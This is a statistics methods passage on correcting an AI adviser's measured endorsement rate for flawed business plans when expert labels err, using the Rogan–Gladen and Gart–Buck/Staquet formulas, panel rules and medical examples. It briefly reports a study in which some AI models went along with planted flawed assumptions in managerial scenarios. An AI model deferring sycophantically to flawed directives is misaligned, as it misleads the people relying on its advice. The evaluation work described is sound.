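An expert can rank plans correctly and still mislabel many of them by drawing the line between "flawed" and "sound" in the wrong place. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, found something close to this at a Canadian programme that advises inventors. The programme's staff rated each idea on 37 points and forecast whether it would reach the market. Åstebro and Koehler tracked the outcomes of 559 ideas. The staff had ranked the ideas accurately, but their forecasts were too optimistic overall and too close to certainty, whether they predicted success or failure. The researchers attributed this to the staff concentrating on the details of each idea and neglecting how rarely inventions sell.

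Suppose such experts call an idea "flawed" when they think it is more likely to fail than succeed. Their optimism makes them label more weak ideas "sound", which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. For estimating e1, optimism is better than pessimism, because missed flaws leave m1 unbiased when the errors are independent. A panel of pessimists with the same ability to rank plans would distort m1 more.

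The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't show how often experts mistake sound plans for flawed ones, or flawed plans for sound ones. Astebro and Elhedhli, in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, modelled how experts judge early ventures on 37 characteristics by counting the good and bad signs separately. The model predicted 86.0% of later outcomes correctly. But if no more than 14% of ventures succeed, rejecting all of them is at least as accurate, with a sensitivity to flawed plans of 100% and a specificity of zero. Åstebro and Koehler cite a result in which 51 venture capitalists averaged between 17.1% and 39.5% correct, while a formula that gave every cue equal weight reached 60%. Those figures don't separate the two kinds of error either.

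| Study | What "flawed" means | Se | Sp | Se + Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and Sansone, non-winners | Closed or never started within three years | same as the false-alarm rate | depends on cut-off | about 1 |
| McKenzie and Sansone, best firms | Outside the top tenth | 90–91% | 13–16% | 1.03–1.07 |
| Fafchamps and Woodruff | Growth below the midpoint | about 55% | about 55% | about 1.10 |
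| Scott and colleagues | Never reached regular sales | about 52% | about 58% | about 1.11 |
| Example in the text | Disqualifying defect | 75% | 85% | 1.60 |

### Why failure is a poor stand-in for a flaw

The experts in these studies appear far less accurate than those in the example, and they may be. But even an expert who spotted every flaw in a plan would predict outcomes poorly, because firms succeed and fail for many reasons that no plan contains.

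In the Nigerian competition, outcomes depended partly on luck. The organisers gave 720 of the 1,200 grants, which averaged almost US$50,000, by lottery among the semi-finalists. According to earlier work that McKenzie and Sansone cite, winning the lottery made new firms more likely to open and existing ones more likely to survive. So two owners could have submitted equally good plans, and one could have been recorded as a success and the other as a failure because only one won the lottery. At the MIT service, a founder who dropped a venture to take a good job counts as a failure in the data, although the staff said they regarded a well-informed decision to stop as a success.

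Suppose 60% of the 400 flawed plans fail, as do 20% of the 600 sound ones. Of the 360 failures, 240 had a flaw, and of the 640 survivors, 160 did. The experts label 75% of the flawed plans and 15% of the sound ones "flawed", and within each group they are equally likely to flag plans that later fail and plans that survive. They therefore flag 198 of the failures and 192 of the survivors. A researcher who uses failure as the standard will report a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 70%, which sum to 1.25 instead of the true 1.60.

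In general,

apparent Se + Sp − 1 = (share flawed among failures − share flawed among survivors) × (true Se + Sp − 1).

The example's experts would score an apparent 1.10 if the two shares differed by only 17 points, say 50% of failures and 33% of survivors. A gap that small doesn't seem unrealistic for small businesses. The results from Ghana and MIT are therefore compatible both with experts who are quite good at finding defects and with experts who are poor at it. The Nigerian result is harder to explain this way, because a sum of exactly 1 means either that the scores carried no information about defects or that defects were unrelated to which of these firms survived.

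Judging experts by outcomes can also make them look more accurate than they are. Scott and colleagues point out that the Canadian programme told inventors its verdicts. An inventor who hears that an idea is hopeless may abandon it, and the verdict then looks like a correct forecast.

Most advisers also don't get the practice that would make them accurate. Fafchamps and Woodruff cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts forecast well when the outcome is reasonably predictable and they have long experience with quick feedback. Most of the Ghanaian judges did not regularly pick promising small firms, and they had probably seldom learned whether any past picks were right.

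Having someone carry out every plan can narrow the gap between plan and outcome. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned research idea and wrote a short paper about it. Some ideas came from human experts and some from a language model. Other experts had already scored the ideas as proposals, and reviewers who didn't know the source then scored the finished work. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, which closed the lead the model's ideas had held as proposals.

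Random assignment keeps an idea from doing well merely because it attracted a more dedicated author. The results still don't convert into Se and Sp, because they are average scores with no cutoff between flawed and sound, and the later scores also come from experts. The results do suggest that a panel's error rates depend on who wrote the plan. Experts who were too generous to a language model's proposals might also be too generous to a plan that a baker had a chatbot write. Sensitivity measured on plans that owners wrote themselves would then be too high for her plan.

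### Planted flaws

Researchers can test how well experts spot errors by inserting known errors into a document and counting how many experts mention them. The best-known experiments did this with reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

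Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones, to 607 reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between a quarter and a third of the major errors in each. Training made little difference.

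That is a sensitivity per error, which differs from Se because an expert who spots one fatal defect in a plan and misses seven others will still label the plan "flawed". If reviewers found each error with a probability of 25%, independently of the others, they would find at least one error in 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of papers with eight errors, but in only 25% of papers with one. A test of business advisers should therefore plant as many flaws in each plan as real flawed plans tend to have, which for many owners may be just one. Reviewers can also find an error without thinking it disqualifying. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, but so had some of those who didn't reject it.

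The result also depends on which flaws the researchers plant. Suppose half of natural flaws are arithmetic errors, which experts catch 95% of the time, and half are misjudged markets, which they catch 55% of the time. The experts' true sensitivity is then 75%. Arithmetic errors are much easier to plant, and if they make up nine-tenths of the planted flaws, the measured sensitivity will be 91%.

To measure specificity, researchers need plans that they know to be sound, rather than plans with planted flaws. Showing that a plan has no defect is much harder than showing that it has one. Researchers could repair a plan, for example by giving the baker a five-year loan that she can afford, and see whether the experts still call it flawed. But the repaired plan may have another, unnoticed defect. If 10% of the supposedly sound plans have one, and the experts catch 75% of those and wrongly flag 15%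 of the truly sound plans, they will flag 21% of the set. Their specificity will appear to be 79% when it is 85%. Asking the experts to name the defect helps, because someone can then check whether it is on the written list and actually in the plan.

This gap matters because m1 depends much more on false alarms than on missed flaws, and planted flaws can measure only the rate of missed flaws.

Researchers can avoid relying on expert labels by planting flaws in the plans they show the AI, as *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* did for business advice. The share of altered plans that the AI endorses is then e1 for flaws of that kind, with no need for Se or Sp. The researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 scenarios covering strategic, tactical and operational decisions. Some models challenged the flawed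 assumptions and others tended to comply with them. Because the flaws were planted, mislabelled plans can't have produced that difference, as they could in a comparison that relied on expert labels.

A scenario written around a flaw is less realistic, because it contains less of the irrelevant detail that would hide an owner's own mistake. In the managerial study the flaw also arrives as a directive from a manager, so a model that goes along with it may have missed the problem or may be deferring to the boss. A compromise is to start from plans that real owners wrote and change one term, for instance by shortening the baker's loan from five years to twelve months. This keeps the wording natural, and any defects already in the plan don't matter because F is 1 either way. The resulting rate still applies only to the kinds of flaws that researchers thought to plant. This method also leaves e0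 unknown, since estimating it again requires sound plans.

### What a panel adds

Where researchers need labels for ordinary plans, they can ask several experts and combine their verdicts. How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose three experts each have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85%, and that they err independently of one another as well as of the AI. A majority labels a flawed plan "flawed" if all three experts catch the flaw or exactly two do:

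0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

Replacing 0.75 with 0.15 in the same sum gives the majority's false-alarm rate, 6%. Requiring unanimity lowers sensitivity to 0.75³, or 42%, but also lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.15³, or about one sound plan in 300. The table applies each rule to the 1,000 plans, where the true rate on flawed plans is 30% and the true gap is 50 points.

| Who must say "flawed" | Se | Sp | Plans labelled "flawed" | Measured rate m1 | Measured gap |
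|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single expert | 0.75 | 0.85 | 390 | 41.5% | 30.3 points |
| At least one of three | 0.98 | 0.61 | 625 | 48.5% | 30.7 points |
| At least two of three | 0.84 | 0.94 | 374 | 34.9% | 40.1 points |
| All three | 0.42 | 0.997 | 171 | 30.6% | 35.5 points |

Requiring every expert to agree that a plan is flawed almost removes the bias in m1, but it misses more than half of the flawed plans. Those plans end up in the "sound" group and lower its endorsement rate, so a majority vote gives a better estimate of the gap. The choice of rule matters even more when flaws are rare. With 100 flawed plans in the 1,000, m1 is 62.1% with a single expert, 49.7% with a majority vote and 33.4% with a unanimous panel.

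Requiring three experts to agree that a plan is flawed takes about 1,630 readings for 1,000 plans instead of 3,000, because a plan needs no further reading once one expert has called it sound. The first expert reads all 1,000 plans, the second reads the 390 that the first flagged, and the third reads the 239 or so that both flagged. The later readers shouldn't know that a colleague has already flagged the plan, so it helps to mix in some plans that no one has flagged. The drawback of requiring unanimity is that it leaves fewer labelled plans, mostly with flaws that are plain to everyone.

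These figures also assume that the experts don't share prejudices, which is optimistic. Suppose 5% of the sound plans have a feature, such as a street that already has several bakeries, that makes every expert call them flawed. Each expert's false-alarm rate is still 15%, and the remaining errors are still independent. The unanimous panel then flags about 31 sound plans instead of 2, and m1 rises from 30.6% to 37.7%. A third expert from the same background does little to correct an error that all three make, so it might be better to recruit someone with different experience.

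How much experts disagree gives some idea of whether the assumed error rates are plausible. Two independent experts with the example's error rates would agree on 70% of the 1,000 plans, which is a kappa of 0.36. Hirota and colleagues' experts showed close to zero agreement on technical validity, so they can't have been judging one shared standard that accurately. In Ghana, the most and least favourable judges on a panel typically differed by almost 1.2 standard deviations about the same firm, after Fafchamps and Woodruff had adjusted for how harshly each judge marked. They note that there is no absolute standard for how much disagreement is too much. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since experts who share a prejudice would agree.

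### How panels work in practice

Medical researchers have used expert panels as reference standards for decades, but many say too little about the panels for readers to estimate their error rates. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 diagnostic studies that used such panels. Key information about the panel's methods was incomplete in 67 of them (83%). A quarter did not fully describe who sat on the panel, and more than two-thirds did not fully describe how it reached its decisions.

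Among the 63 studies that reported panel size, the most common size was two members (29 studies), followed by three (18 studies). A two-member panel's results depend heavily on how disagreements are resolved, but only 29 of the 81 studies reported this. Some called in another expert, which amounts to a majority vote of three. One study of heart disease treated disagreement as absence of the disease, which is the unanimity rule. In the running example, two independent experts produce an m1 of 32.8% if a "flawed" label needs both votes and 45.4% if it needs only one, so readers can't tell which figure applies unless a study states its rule.

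Most of these panels decided by consensus, often without reporting whether members had first formed a view on their own. The calculations for three experts don't apply to a panel that talks before it votes. Discussion may help, because a member who has noticed the loan can point it out to the others, but a confident member who is wrong can also persuade the rest. If members record a verdict before they talk, researchers can report both the independent votes and the final decision.

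The panel's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. In 79 of the 81 studies the panel worked from written summaries, and in only nine did it also see original material such as X-ray images. If the summary of the baker's plan omits the repayment date, no expert can find the defect, and the panel's sensitivity to that kind of flaw is zero. The experts should read the same text that the AI receives.

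Experts judging a plan should not read the AI's reply. An adviser who has just read a persuasive endorsement of the second bakery may well call the plan sound, which takes a plan that the AI wrongly endorsed out of the "flawed" group and makes m1 look better. Bertens and colleagues found 53 studies that mentioned blinding. Of these, 21 gave the panel every test result and 32 withheld at least one, including 23 that withheld the result of the test under evaluation. Two studies had their panels decide first without the test result and then with it, so readers could see how far the result had swayed the panel.

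## Correcting the rate when the experts' false-alarm rate is known

Researchers can correct the measured rate without finding out which plans the experts mislabelled. If they know how often the experts call a sound plan "flawed", they can work out how many sound plans are in the "flawed" group and how many of those the AI endorsed, then subtract both numbers from the group's totals. In the example, this corrects the measured 41.5% to the true 30%. Like the mixture formula, the method assumes independent errors.

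### The Rogan–Gladen formula

It helps to start with a simpler question: what share of the plans are flawed? The experts label 39% of the 1,000 plans "flawed", but that figure includes false alarms and leaves out missed flaws. The share of "flawed" labels is

P(L = 1) = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

π = (P(L = 1) + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

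In the example, this is (0.39 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.24/0.60, or 40%, the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

The adjustment can be large even for a good test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3%, tested positive. A separate validation study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which gives a corrected rate of 2.4%. More than half of the positive results were probably false. The specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If that person had tested negative,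 the corrected rate would have been 5.7%.

The formula gives no answer when the experts' labels are no better than chance (Se + Sp = 1), because the denominator is zero. Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula still works if experts do worse than chance, provided that we know how much worse.

### From the share flawed to the endorsement rate

The same step works on the endorsed plans alone. A share π·e1 of all plans are flawed and endorsed, and the experts flag these at the rate Se. A share (1 − π)·e0 are sound and endorsed, and the experts flag these at the rate 1 − Sp. So

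P(E = 1, L = 1) = π·e1·Se + (1 − π)·e0·(1 − Sp).

The share of all plans that the AI endorses is P(E = 1) = π·e1 + (1 − π)·e0. Multiplying this by the false-alarm rate and subtracting it removes the sound plans:

P(E = 1, L = 1) − (1 − Sp)·P(E = 1) = π·e1·(Se + Sp − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen formula, rearranged, gives P(L = 1) − (1 − Sp) = π(Se + Sp − 1). Dividing one by the other leaves e1:

e1 = [P(E = 1, L = 1) − (1 − Sp)·P(E = 1)] / [P(L = 1) − (1 − Sp)].

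Everything on the right except Sp comes from the study's own two-by-two table. In the example, the experts flagged 390 plans, the AI endorsed 162 of those, and it endorsed 600 plans overall, so

e1 = (0.162 − 0.15 × 0.60) / (0.39 − 0.15) = 0.072/0.24 = 0.30.

This works because the experts' totals are the same as if they had flagged plans in two rounds. In the first round, they would flag 15% of all the plans at random, or 150 plans. The AI would endorse 90 of these, because it endorses 60% of plans overall. In the second round, they would flag another 240 plans, all of them flawed. The two rounds together give the experts' actual totals of 300 flawed plans and 90 sound ones. Taking the first round away leaves 240 flawed plans, of which the AI endorsed 72.

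The derivation relies on independence when it applies the same Se and Sp to endorsed plans as to all others. If experts tend to miss the flaws that the AI also misses, their sensitivity is lower among endorsed plans, and the formula gives a wrong answer.

If the errors are independent, the formula also corrects the comparisons that were wrong under m1. The improved AI looked slightly worse than its predecessor under m1, at 42.3% against 41.5%, but its corrected rate is lower, at 28% against 30%. When only 100 of the 1,000 plans are flawed, m1 is 62.1%, but the corrected rate is still 30%. Researchers can therefore compare corrected rates from two sets of plans even if flaws are much rarer in one of them, though the corrected rate for that set is much less certain.

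Gart and Buck derived the correction for e1 in 1966 for comparing a screening test with a reference test, so it is older than the formula it builds on here. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) published another version for the common situation in which doctors have to establish a patient's status with imperfect tests. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues show that the two versions are equivalent. Sherwin derived the correction again from scratch and found that his equations match both. All of them write it in terms of the new test's sensitivity, which for an AI adviser is 1 − e1.

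### Why the experts' sensitivity drops out

The term Se + Sp − 1 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Missed flaws don't affect the corrected rate, just as they alone didn't bias m1. Researchers need only the false-alarm rate to correct e1.

The published formulas can make this hard to see. Sherwin's equation for a test's sensitivity includes both of the reference's error rates, and he works through one set of results twice. The new test's corrected sensitivity is 91% if the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. It is 85% if the reference's sensitivity is 75% and its specificity is 90%. The whole drop comes from the change in specificity, though readers might attribute some of it to the reference's much lower sensitivity.

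*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* compared software that looks for strokes on head scans with a consensus of human readers. The researchers no longer had the readers' separate verdicts, so they couldn't measure how often readers disagreed. Instead, they recalculated the software's accuracy for nine combinations of assumed error rates, using three values for the consensus's sensitivity and three for its specificity. Those nine combinations can produce only three corrected sensitivities for the software under the formula above, one for each assumed specificity.

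The rate on sound plans has a matching formula, which uses the experts' sensitivity and does not need their false-alarm rate:

e0 = [P(E = 1, L = 0) − (1 − Se)·P(E = 1)] / [P(L = 0) − (1 − Se)].

In the paper's example, the corrected rate is (0.438 − 0.25 × 0.60)/(0.61 − 0.25) = 0.288/0.36, or 80%. Estimating π or the gap between e0 and e1 requires both of the experts' error rates.

The false-alarm rate is the harder of the two to measure because planted flaws don't reveal it. An error in the assumed rate can also change the corrected rate substantially. In the example, if the true false-alarm rate is 15%, assuming 10% gives a corrected rate of 35%, while assuming 20% gives 22%.

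Edwards and colleagues add that the error rates must be transportable, meaning that rates measured elsewhere must also hold in the study that uses them. A panel that wrongly flags 15% of sound restaurant plans may wrongly flag a much larger share of sound software plans if its members have never run a software firm. The safest source for these rates is a random sample of the study's own plans, labelled by the same panel and then checked much more thoroughly.

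### A medical case

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Anal Cytology*, Mathews, Cachay and colleagues (2010) applied the correction to data from 261 adults with HIV. They wanted to know how well cytology, the examination of cells from a swab, detects high-grade precancerous changes. They compared the cytology results with biopsies, which can also be wrong.

| | Biopsy positive | Biopsy negative | Total |
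|---|---|---|---|
| Cytology positive | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Cytology negative | 22 | 177 | 199 |
| Total | 62 | 199 | 261 |

Cytology detected 40 of the 62 cases that biopsy found, an apparent sensitivity of 65%. It missed the other 22, so its apparent miss rate, which corresponds to m1, was 35%. Mathews and colleagues took the biopsy's sensitivity to be 74% and its specificity to be 91%, so its false-alarm rate was 9%. Subtracting 9% of all 261 patients from the 62 positive biopsies leaves 38.5. Subtracting 9% of the 199 patients with negative cytology from the 22 apparent misses leaves 4.1. The corrected miss rate is 4.1/38.5, or 11%, and the corrected sensitivity is 89%.

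A doctor would treat a test that misses one case in nine very differently from one that misses one in three, and that difference depends entirely on the 9% false-alarm rate. The 9% came from a study of biopsies in gynaecological patients, so the correction assumes that biopsies from a different part of the body produce false alarms equally often. If the rate were 5%, the corrected sensitivity would be 75%. The doctors also took the cells and the biopsy at the same kind of examination, and if the two tests tend to be wrong about the same patients, the estimate would be wrong even with an accurate false-alarm rate.

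### Plausible corrections that make the estimate worse

Other calculations that use the same error rates move the estimate away from the truth, even though they look reasonable. The table applies three of them to the current example and to the one at the start, where 200 of the 1,000 plans were flawed and the experts had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Calculation | 400 flawed plans (true rate 30%) | 200 flawed plans (true rate 25%) |
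|---|---|---|
| No correction (m1) | 41.5% | 45.0% |
| m1 put into the Rogan–Gladen formula | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Plans weighted by their probability of being flawed | 49.1% | 52.4% |
| Formula attributed to Brenner | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Gart–Buck and Staquet correction | 30.0% | 25.0% |

The easiest mistake is to put m1 straight into the Rogan–Gladen formula, which gives (0.415 + 0.85 − 1)/0.60, or 44%. The formula corrects a proportion when the thing being counted is mismeasured. Edwards and colleagues, for example, counted people with HIV using a test that was sometimes wrong about who had it. An endorsement study counts endorsements correctly, but the experts put some plans in the wrong group. The formula would therefore correct for errors in counting endorsements, which didn't occur, and leave the sound plans in the group labeled flawed.

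The mistake attributed to Brenner has caused a dispute. Brenner published a paper in 1996 on correcting for an imperfect reference. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues took two of its formulas to be corrections for a new test's sensitivity and specificity, and compared these formulas with Staquet's in simulations. They drew 200 samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000 patients. In one setting, 30% of patients had the disease, the reference had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the new test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. In two other settings, the new test was better than the reference or equally good.

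Staquet's correction recovered the true values in all three settings, although it needed more than 200 patients when the new test was better than the reference. The Brenner formula always underestimated sensitivity, by more than 10 points, and making no correction gave results closer to the truth. On the cytology data, the Brenner formula lowered the sensitivity from 65% to 50%, while Staquet's correction raised it to 89%.

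Sherwin believes that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues misread Brenner. In his view, Brenner's equations calculate the apparent sensitivity and specificity from the true ones, and Brenner never solved them for the true ones. The arithmetic fits this explanation, because the formula has the same form as the mixture formula, which turns true rates into measured ones. Putting measured rates into it therefore adds the labelling errors a second time. In the example, the labels move the rate from 30% to 41.5%, and the formula then moves it to 48.8%, as if a second panel had relabelled the plans and treated the first panel's labels as the truth.

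Other researchers have also used the formula as a correction, including in a 2011 dental study that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed. A fluorescence camera detected deep decay in all 21 teeth where visual inspection had found it, and the Brenner formula lowers this sensitivity from 100% to 91%. But if the two methods' errors are independent and the camera does better than chance, false alarms in the visual inspection can only make the measured sensitivity too low, so a correction should never lower it. Staquet's formula gives 109%, an impossible value that partly reflects the small sample.

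### Weighting plans by the probability that they are flawed

Weighting plans by their probability of being flawed is a more tempting mistake because it seems to account for uncertainty. In the example, a plan labelled "flawed" has a 77% probability of being flawed and a plan labelled "sound" has a 16% probability, so a researcher might count them as 0.77 and 0.16 of a flawed plan. The weights correctly add up to 400 flawed plans. But applying them to the 162 endorsements of plans labelled "flawed" and the 438 endorsements of plans labelled "sound" gives 196 endorsements of flawed plans, when there were only 120. The estimated rate is 196/400, or 49%.

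The weights don't account for the AI's answer, which is evidence about whether a plan is flawed. Of the 390 plans labelled "flawed", the AI endorsed 162, and only 90 of those (56%) are really flawed. It did not endorse the other 228, and 210 of those (92%) are flawed. Giving all 390 plans a weight of 0.77 counts too many of the endorsed plans as flawed and too few of the others. This error grows as the AI gets better at recognising flaws.

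Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the size of the error for a similar problem in lending. American lenders must show that they don't discriminate by race, but many are barred from asking applicants their race. Analysts therefore estimate the probability that an applicant belongs to each racial group, for example from the applicant's neighbourhood, and use those probabilities to compare approval rates. Race corresponds to F, neighbourhood to the expert label, and loan approval to endorsement.

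Chen and colleagues prove that in a large sample the weighted estimate for a group is off by

− E[Cov(group membership, outcome | proxy)] / P(group membership).

The covariance measures whether group members get the outcome more or less often than other people with the same proxy value. In the plan example, it is negative because the AI endorses flawed plans less often than sound plans with the same label. Its average over the two labels is −0.076. Dividing that by the 40% of plans that are flawed and reversing the sign gives an error of +0.19, which is the difference between 30% and 49%.

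They tested the method on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' race and the lenders' decisions. Weighting by the racial make-up of each neighbourhood understated the difference in approval rates between white applicants and black or Hispanic ones. Assigning each applicant to a single race when that race's share of the neighbourhood passed a cutoff overstated the difference. Independent errors can't make a gap look larger on average, but these errors weren't independent. The cutoff selected black and Hispanic applicants in neighbourhoods where their group was a large majority, and those applicants had lower approval rates than black and Hispanic applicants living elsewhere.

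Weighting works in one situation, when the outcome depends only on the proxy. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves everyone from a rich neighbourhood and nobody from a poor one. For business plans, the equivalent is an AI that copies the panel's labels. It endorses all 610 plans labelled "sound" and none of the others. Those 610 include the 100 flawed plans that the panel missed, so the AI's true endorsement rate for flawed plans is 25%. Weighting gives exactly 25%, while the Gart–Buck and Staquet correction gives −38%.

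The correction assumes that endorsement is unrelated to the label among plans with the same true status. Weighting instead assumes that endorsement is unrelated to true status among plans with the same label, which can't be right for an AI that notices any flaws itself. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) takes an approach closer to the correction. It treats the lending problem as one of "quantification", or estimating how common a group is in a sample without having to classify each person correctly. Similarly, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates that 20% of the 600 endorsed plans, or 120, are flawed, without identifying which ones.

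### When experts give probabilities

Some medical researchers recommend asking panels for probabilities because yes-or-no verdicts discard information. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues presented a simulation of this problem at the symposium *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*. Their simulated panel saw the results of several imperfect tests, calculated each patient's probability of disease, and had to classify every patient above 50% as diseased. The main scenario had four tests, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 70%, and 20% of patients had the disease. The forced verdicts biased the estimated accuracy of the new test being evaluated, by an amount that depended on the disease's prevalence and the new test's true accuracy.

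Their conference abstract suggests that researchers consider using probabilities. The published version, *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019), more cautiously leaves it to empirical studies to show whether probabilities reduce the bias.

Caution is justified because simple weighting would increase the error in their main scenario. Suppose the same panel judges business plans, and the AI endorses 30% of flawed plans and 80% of sound ones, with independent errors. The panel calls a plan "flawed" when at least three of the four tests are positive. About a third of its "flawed" labels are wrong, and m1 is 47%. Weighting every plan by the panel's probability gives 55%, even though those probabilities are exactly right.

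Researchers can make better use of the probabilities by plotting the endorsement rate against them. If the errors are independent and the probabilities are accurate, the AI's endorsement rate falls in a straight line from e0, for plans that are certainly sound, to e1, for plans that are certainly flawed. In the running example, the endorsement rate is 71.8% for plans with a 16% probability of being flawed and 41.5% for plans with a 77% probability. Extending the line through those two points to a probability of 100% gives an e1 of 30%. With only two labels, this method is equivalent to the Gart–Buck and Staquet correction, but it can also use finer judgements.

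Probabilities also let a researcher choose a stricter cutoff after the panel has finished. In the four-test scenario, counting a plan as flawed only when all four tests are positive reduces the false-alarm rate from 8% to under 1% and lowers m1 from 47% to 36% before any correction. But only about 5% of plans would get a "flawed" label, so the study would need many more plans.

Both uses require accurate probabilities, and the Canadian programme's forecasts for inventions were inaccurate. Deriving probabilities from votes also has problems. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* describes a clinical trial in which three doctors each decided whether a patient had an infection. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "indeterminate" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, and used the average as the probability of infection.

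If three independent experts with the running example's error rates vote two to one that a plan is flawed, the probability that it is flawed is 83% when 40% of all plans are flawed, and 45% when 10% are. The averaging rule gives 67% in both cases. An average of votes measures agreement, and converting it into a probability also requires the experts' error rates and the share of plans that are flawed.

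### Why the AI must also advise on plans labelled "sound"

A researcher interested in bad advice might give the AI only the 390 plans labelled "flawed", since the headline rate describes those. That saves 610 conversations but makes the correction impossible, because it needs P(E = 1), which is measured over all the plans.

Knowing the label precision gives only a range for the AI's true endorsement rate on flawed plans. Suppose a careful check has shown that 77% of the "flawed" labels are right, so that 300 of the 390 plans are flawed and 90 are sound. The AI endorsed 162 of the 390. If it endorsed all 90 sound plans, it endorsed 72 flawed ones, and its true rate is 72/300, or 24%. If it endorsed no sound plans, all 162 endorsements went to flawed ones, and the rate is 54%. Data from the "flawed" group alone can't narrow this range, even if more plans with that label are collected.

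Some outside knowledge of e0 helps. If the researcher has good reason to think that the AI endorses between 70% and 90% of sound plans, the mixture formula narrows the range to 27–33%. But the AI's answers to plans labelled "sound" are usually easy to collect, since the experts have already read the plans. If coding the replies takes a lot of work, a random sample of the 610 is enough to estimate the endorsement rate in that group.

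The researcher then has to weight the sample to match the original proportions. Suppose the researcher keeps all 390 plans labelled "flawed" and, to have equal numbers, a random 390 of the 610 labelled "sound". This keeps every false alarm but drops more than a third of the sound plans that the experts labelled correctly, so the experts' false-alarm rate rises from 15% to 22%. Using the original 15% on this smaller set gives a corrected endorsement rate of 35%. Counting each sampled plan labelled "sound" as 610/390 plans, or about 1.56, restores the original proportions and gives the correct rate of 30%.

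### When the replies are misread as well

So far we have assumed that the coder records every reply correctly. Suppose instead that the coder recognises 95% of endorsements but also records 10% of the other replies as endorsements, perhaps because they open warmly. On average, the coder then records 153.9 of the 162 real endorsements in the "flawed" group and adds 22.8 false ones, for a total of 176.7. The measured rate rises from 41.5% to 45.3%.

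The Rogan–Gladen formula suits this error because here the endorsements themselves are miscounted. The researcher applies it to each label group separately, using the coder's error rates. For the "flawed" group, that gives (0.453 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1), or 41.5%. The same step for the "sound" group restores its 71.8%, and the correction for wrong labels then gives 30%.

If the coder makes mistakes at the same rates on all plans, the order of the corrections makes no difference. Correcting for the labels first gives 35.5%, and correcting that figure for the coder's mistakes gives 30% again. But the rates may differ between the groups, because replies to plans labelled "flawed" probably contain more praise mixed with warnings, which coders most often get wrong. A researcher can estimate the coder's error rates for each label by having a second person carefully reread a sample of replies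 from each group. Those rates apply to the groups as labelled, so the researcher should correct for the coder's mistakes first and for the labels afterwards.

Correcting the two errors in separate steps also requires the coder's mistakes to be unrelated to the expert's. If the coder knew the expert's labels, the researcher needs to either use a joint correction like the one in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* or have the replies coded again.

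## How uncertain a corrected rate is

The corrected rate of 30% is closer to the truth than the measured 41.5%, but less certain. Another set of 1,000 plans would give slightly different counts, and the correction magnifies such differences. The correction also depends on an estimated false-alarm rate, and that estimate often comes from far fewer plans.

### Sampling error with a known false-alarm rate

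Suppose first that the researchers know the experts' specificity exactly. With a large number of plans, n, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

mean of [(E − e1)(L − (1 − Sp))]² / (n × [P(L = 1) − (1 − Sp)]²),

and the standard error is the square root of this. In the example, each endorsed plan with a "flawed" label contributes (0.70 × 0.85)², or 0.354, to the mean. Each endorsed plan with a "sound" label contributes only (0.70 × 0.15)², or 0.011. The mean over all 1,000 plans is 0.0774 and the denominator is 1,000 × 0.24², or 57.6, so the standard error is 0.037, or 3.7 points.

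The uncorrected rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. For a 95% margin of error of 5 points, researchers need about 2,060 plans if they correct the rate and about 960 if they don't, but the uncorrected rate would still be biased.

The 0.24 in the denominator is π(Se + Sp − 1), so it shrinks when flaws are rare or experts often mislabel plans. If 100 of the 1,000 plans are flawed, it falls to 0.06 and the standard error rises to 12.8 points. A 5-point margin of error would then require about 25,000 plans.

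### Uncertainty in the specificity

The next table keeps the example's counts and changes only the specificity that the researchers assume.

| Assumed Sp | Corrected rate | Standard error if that Sp is exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.415 | 0.025 |
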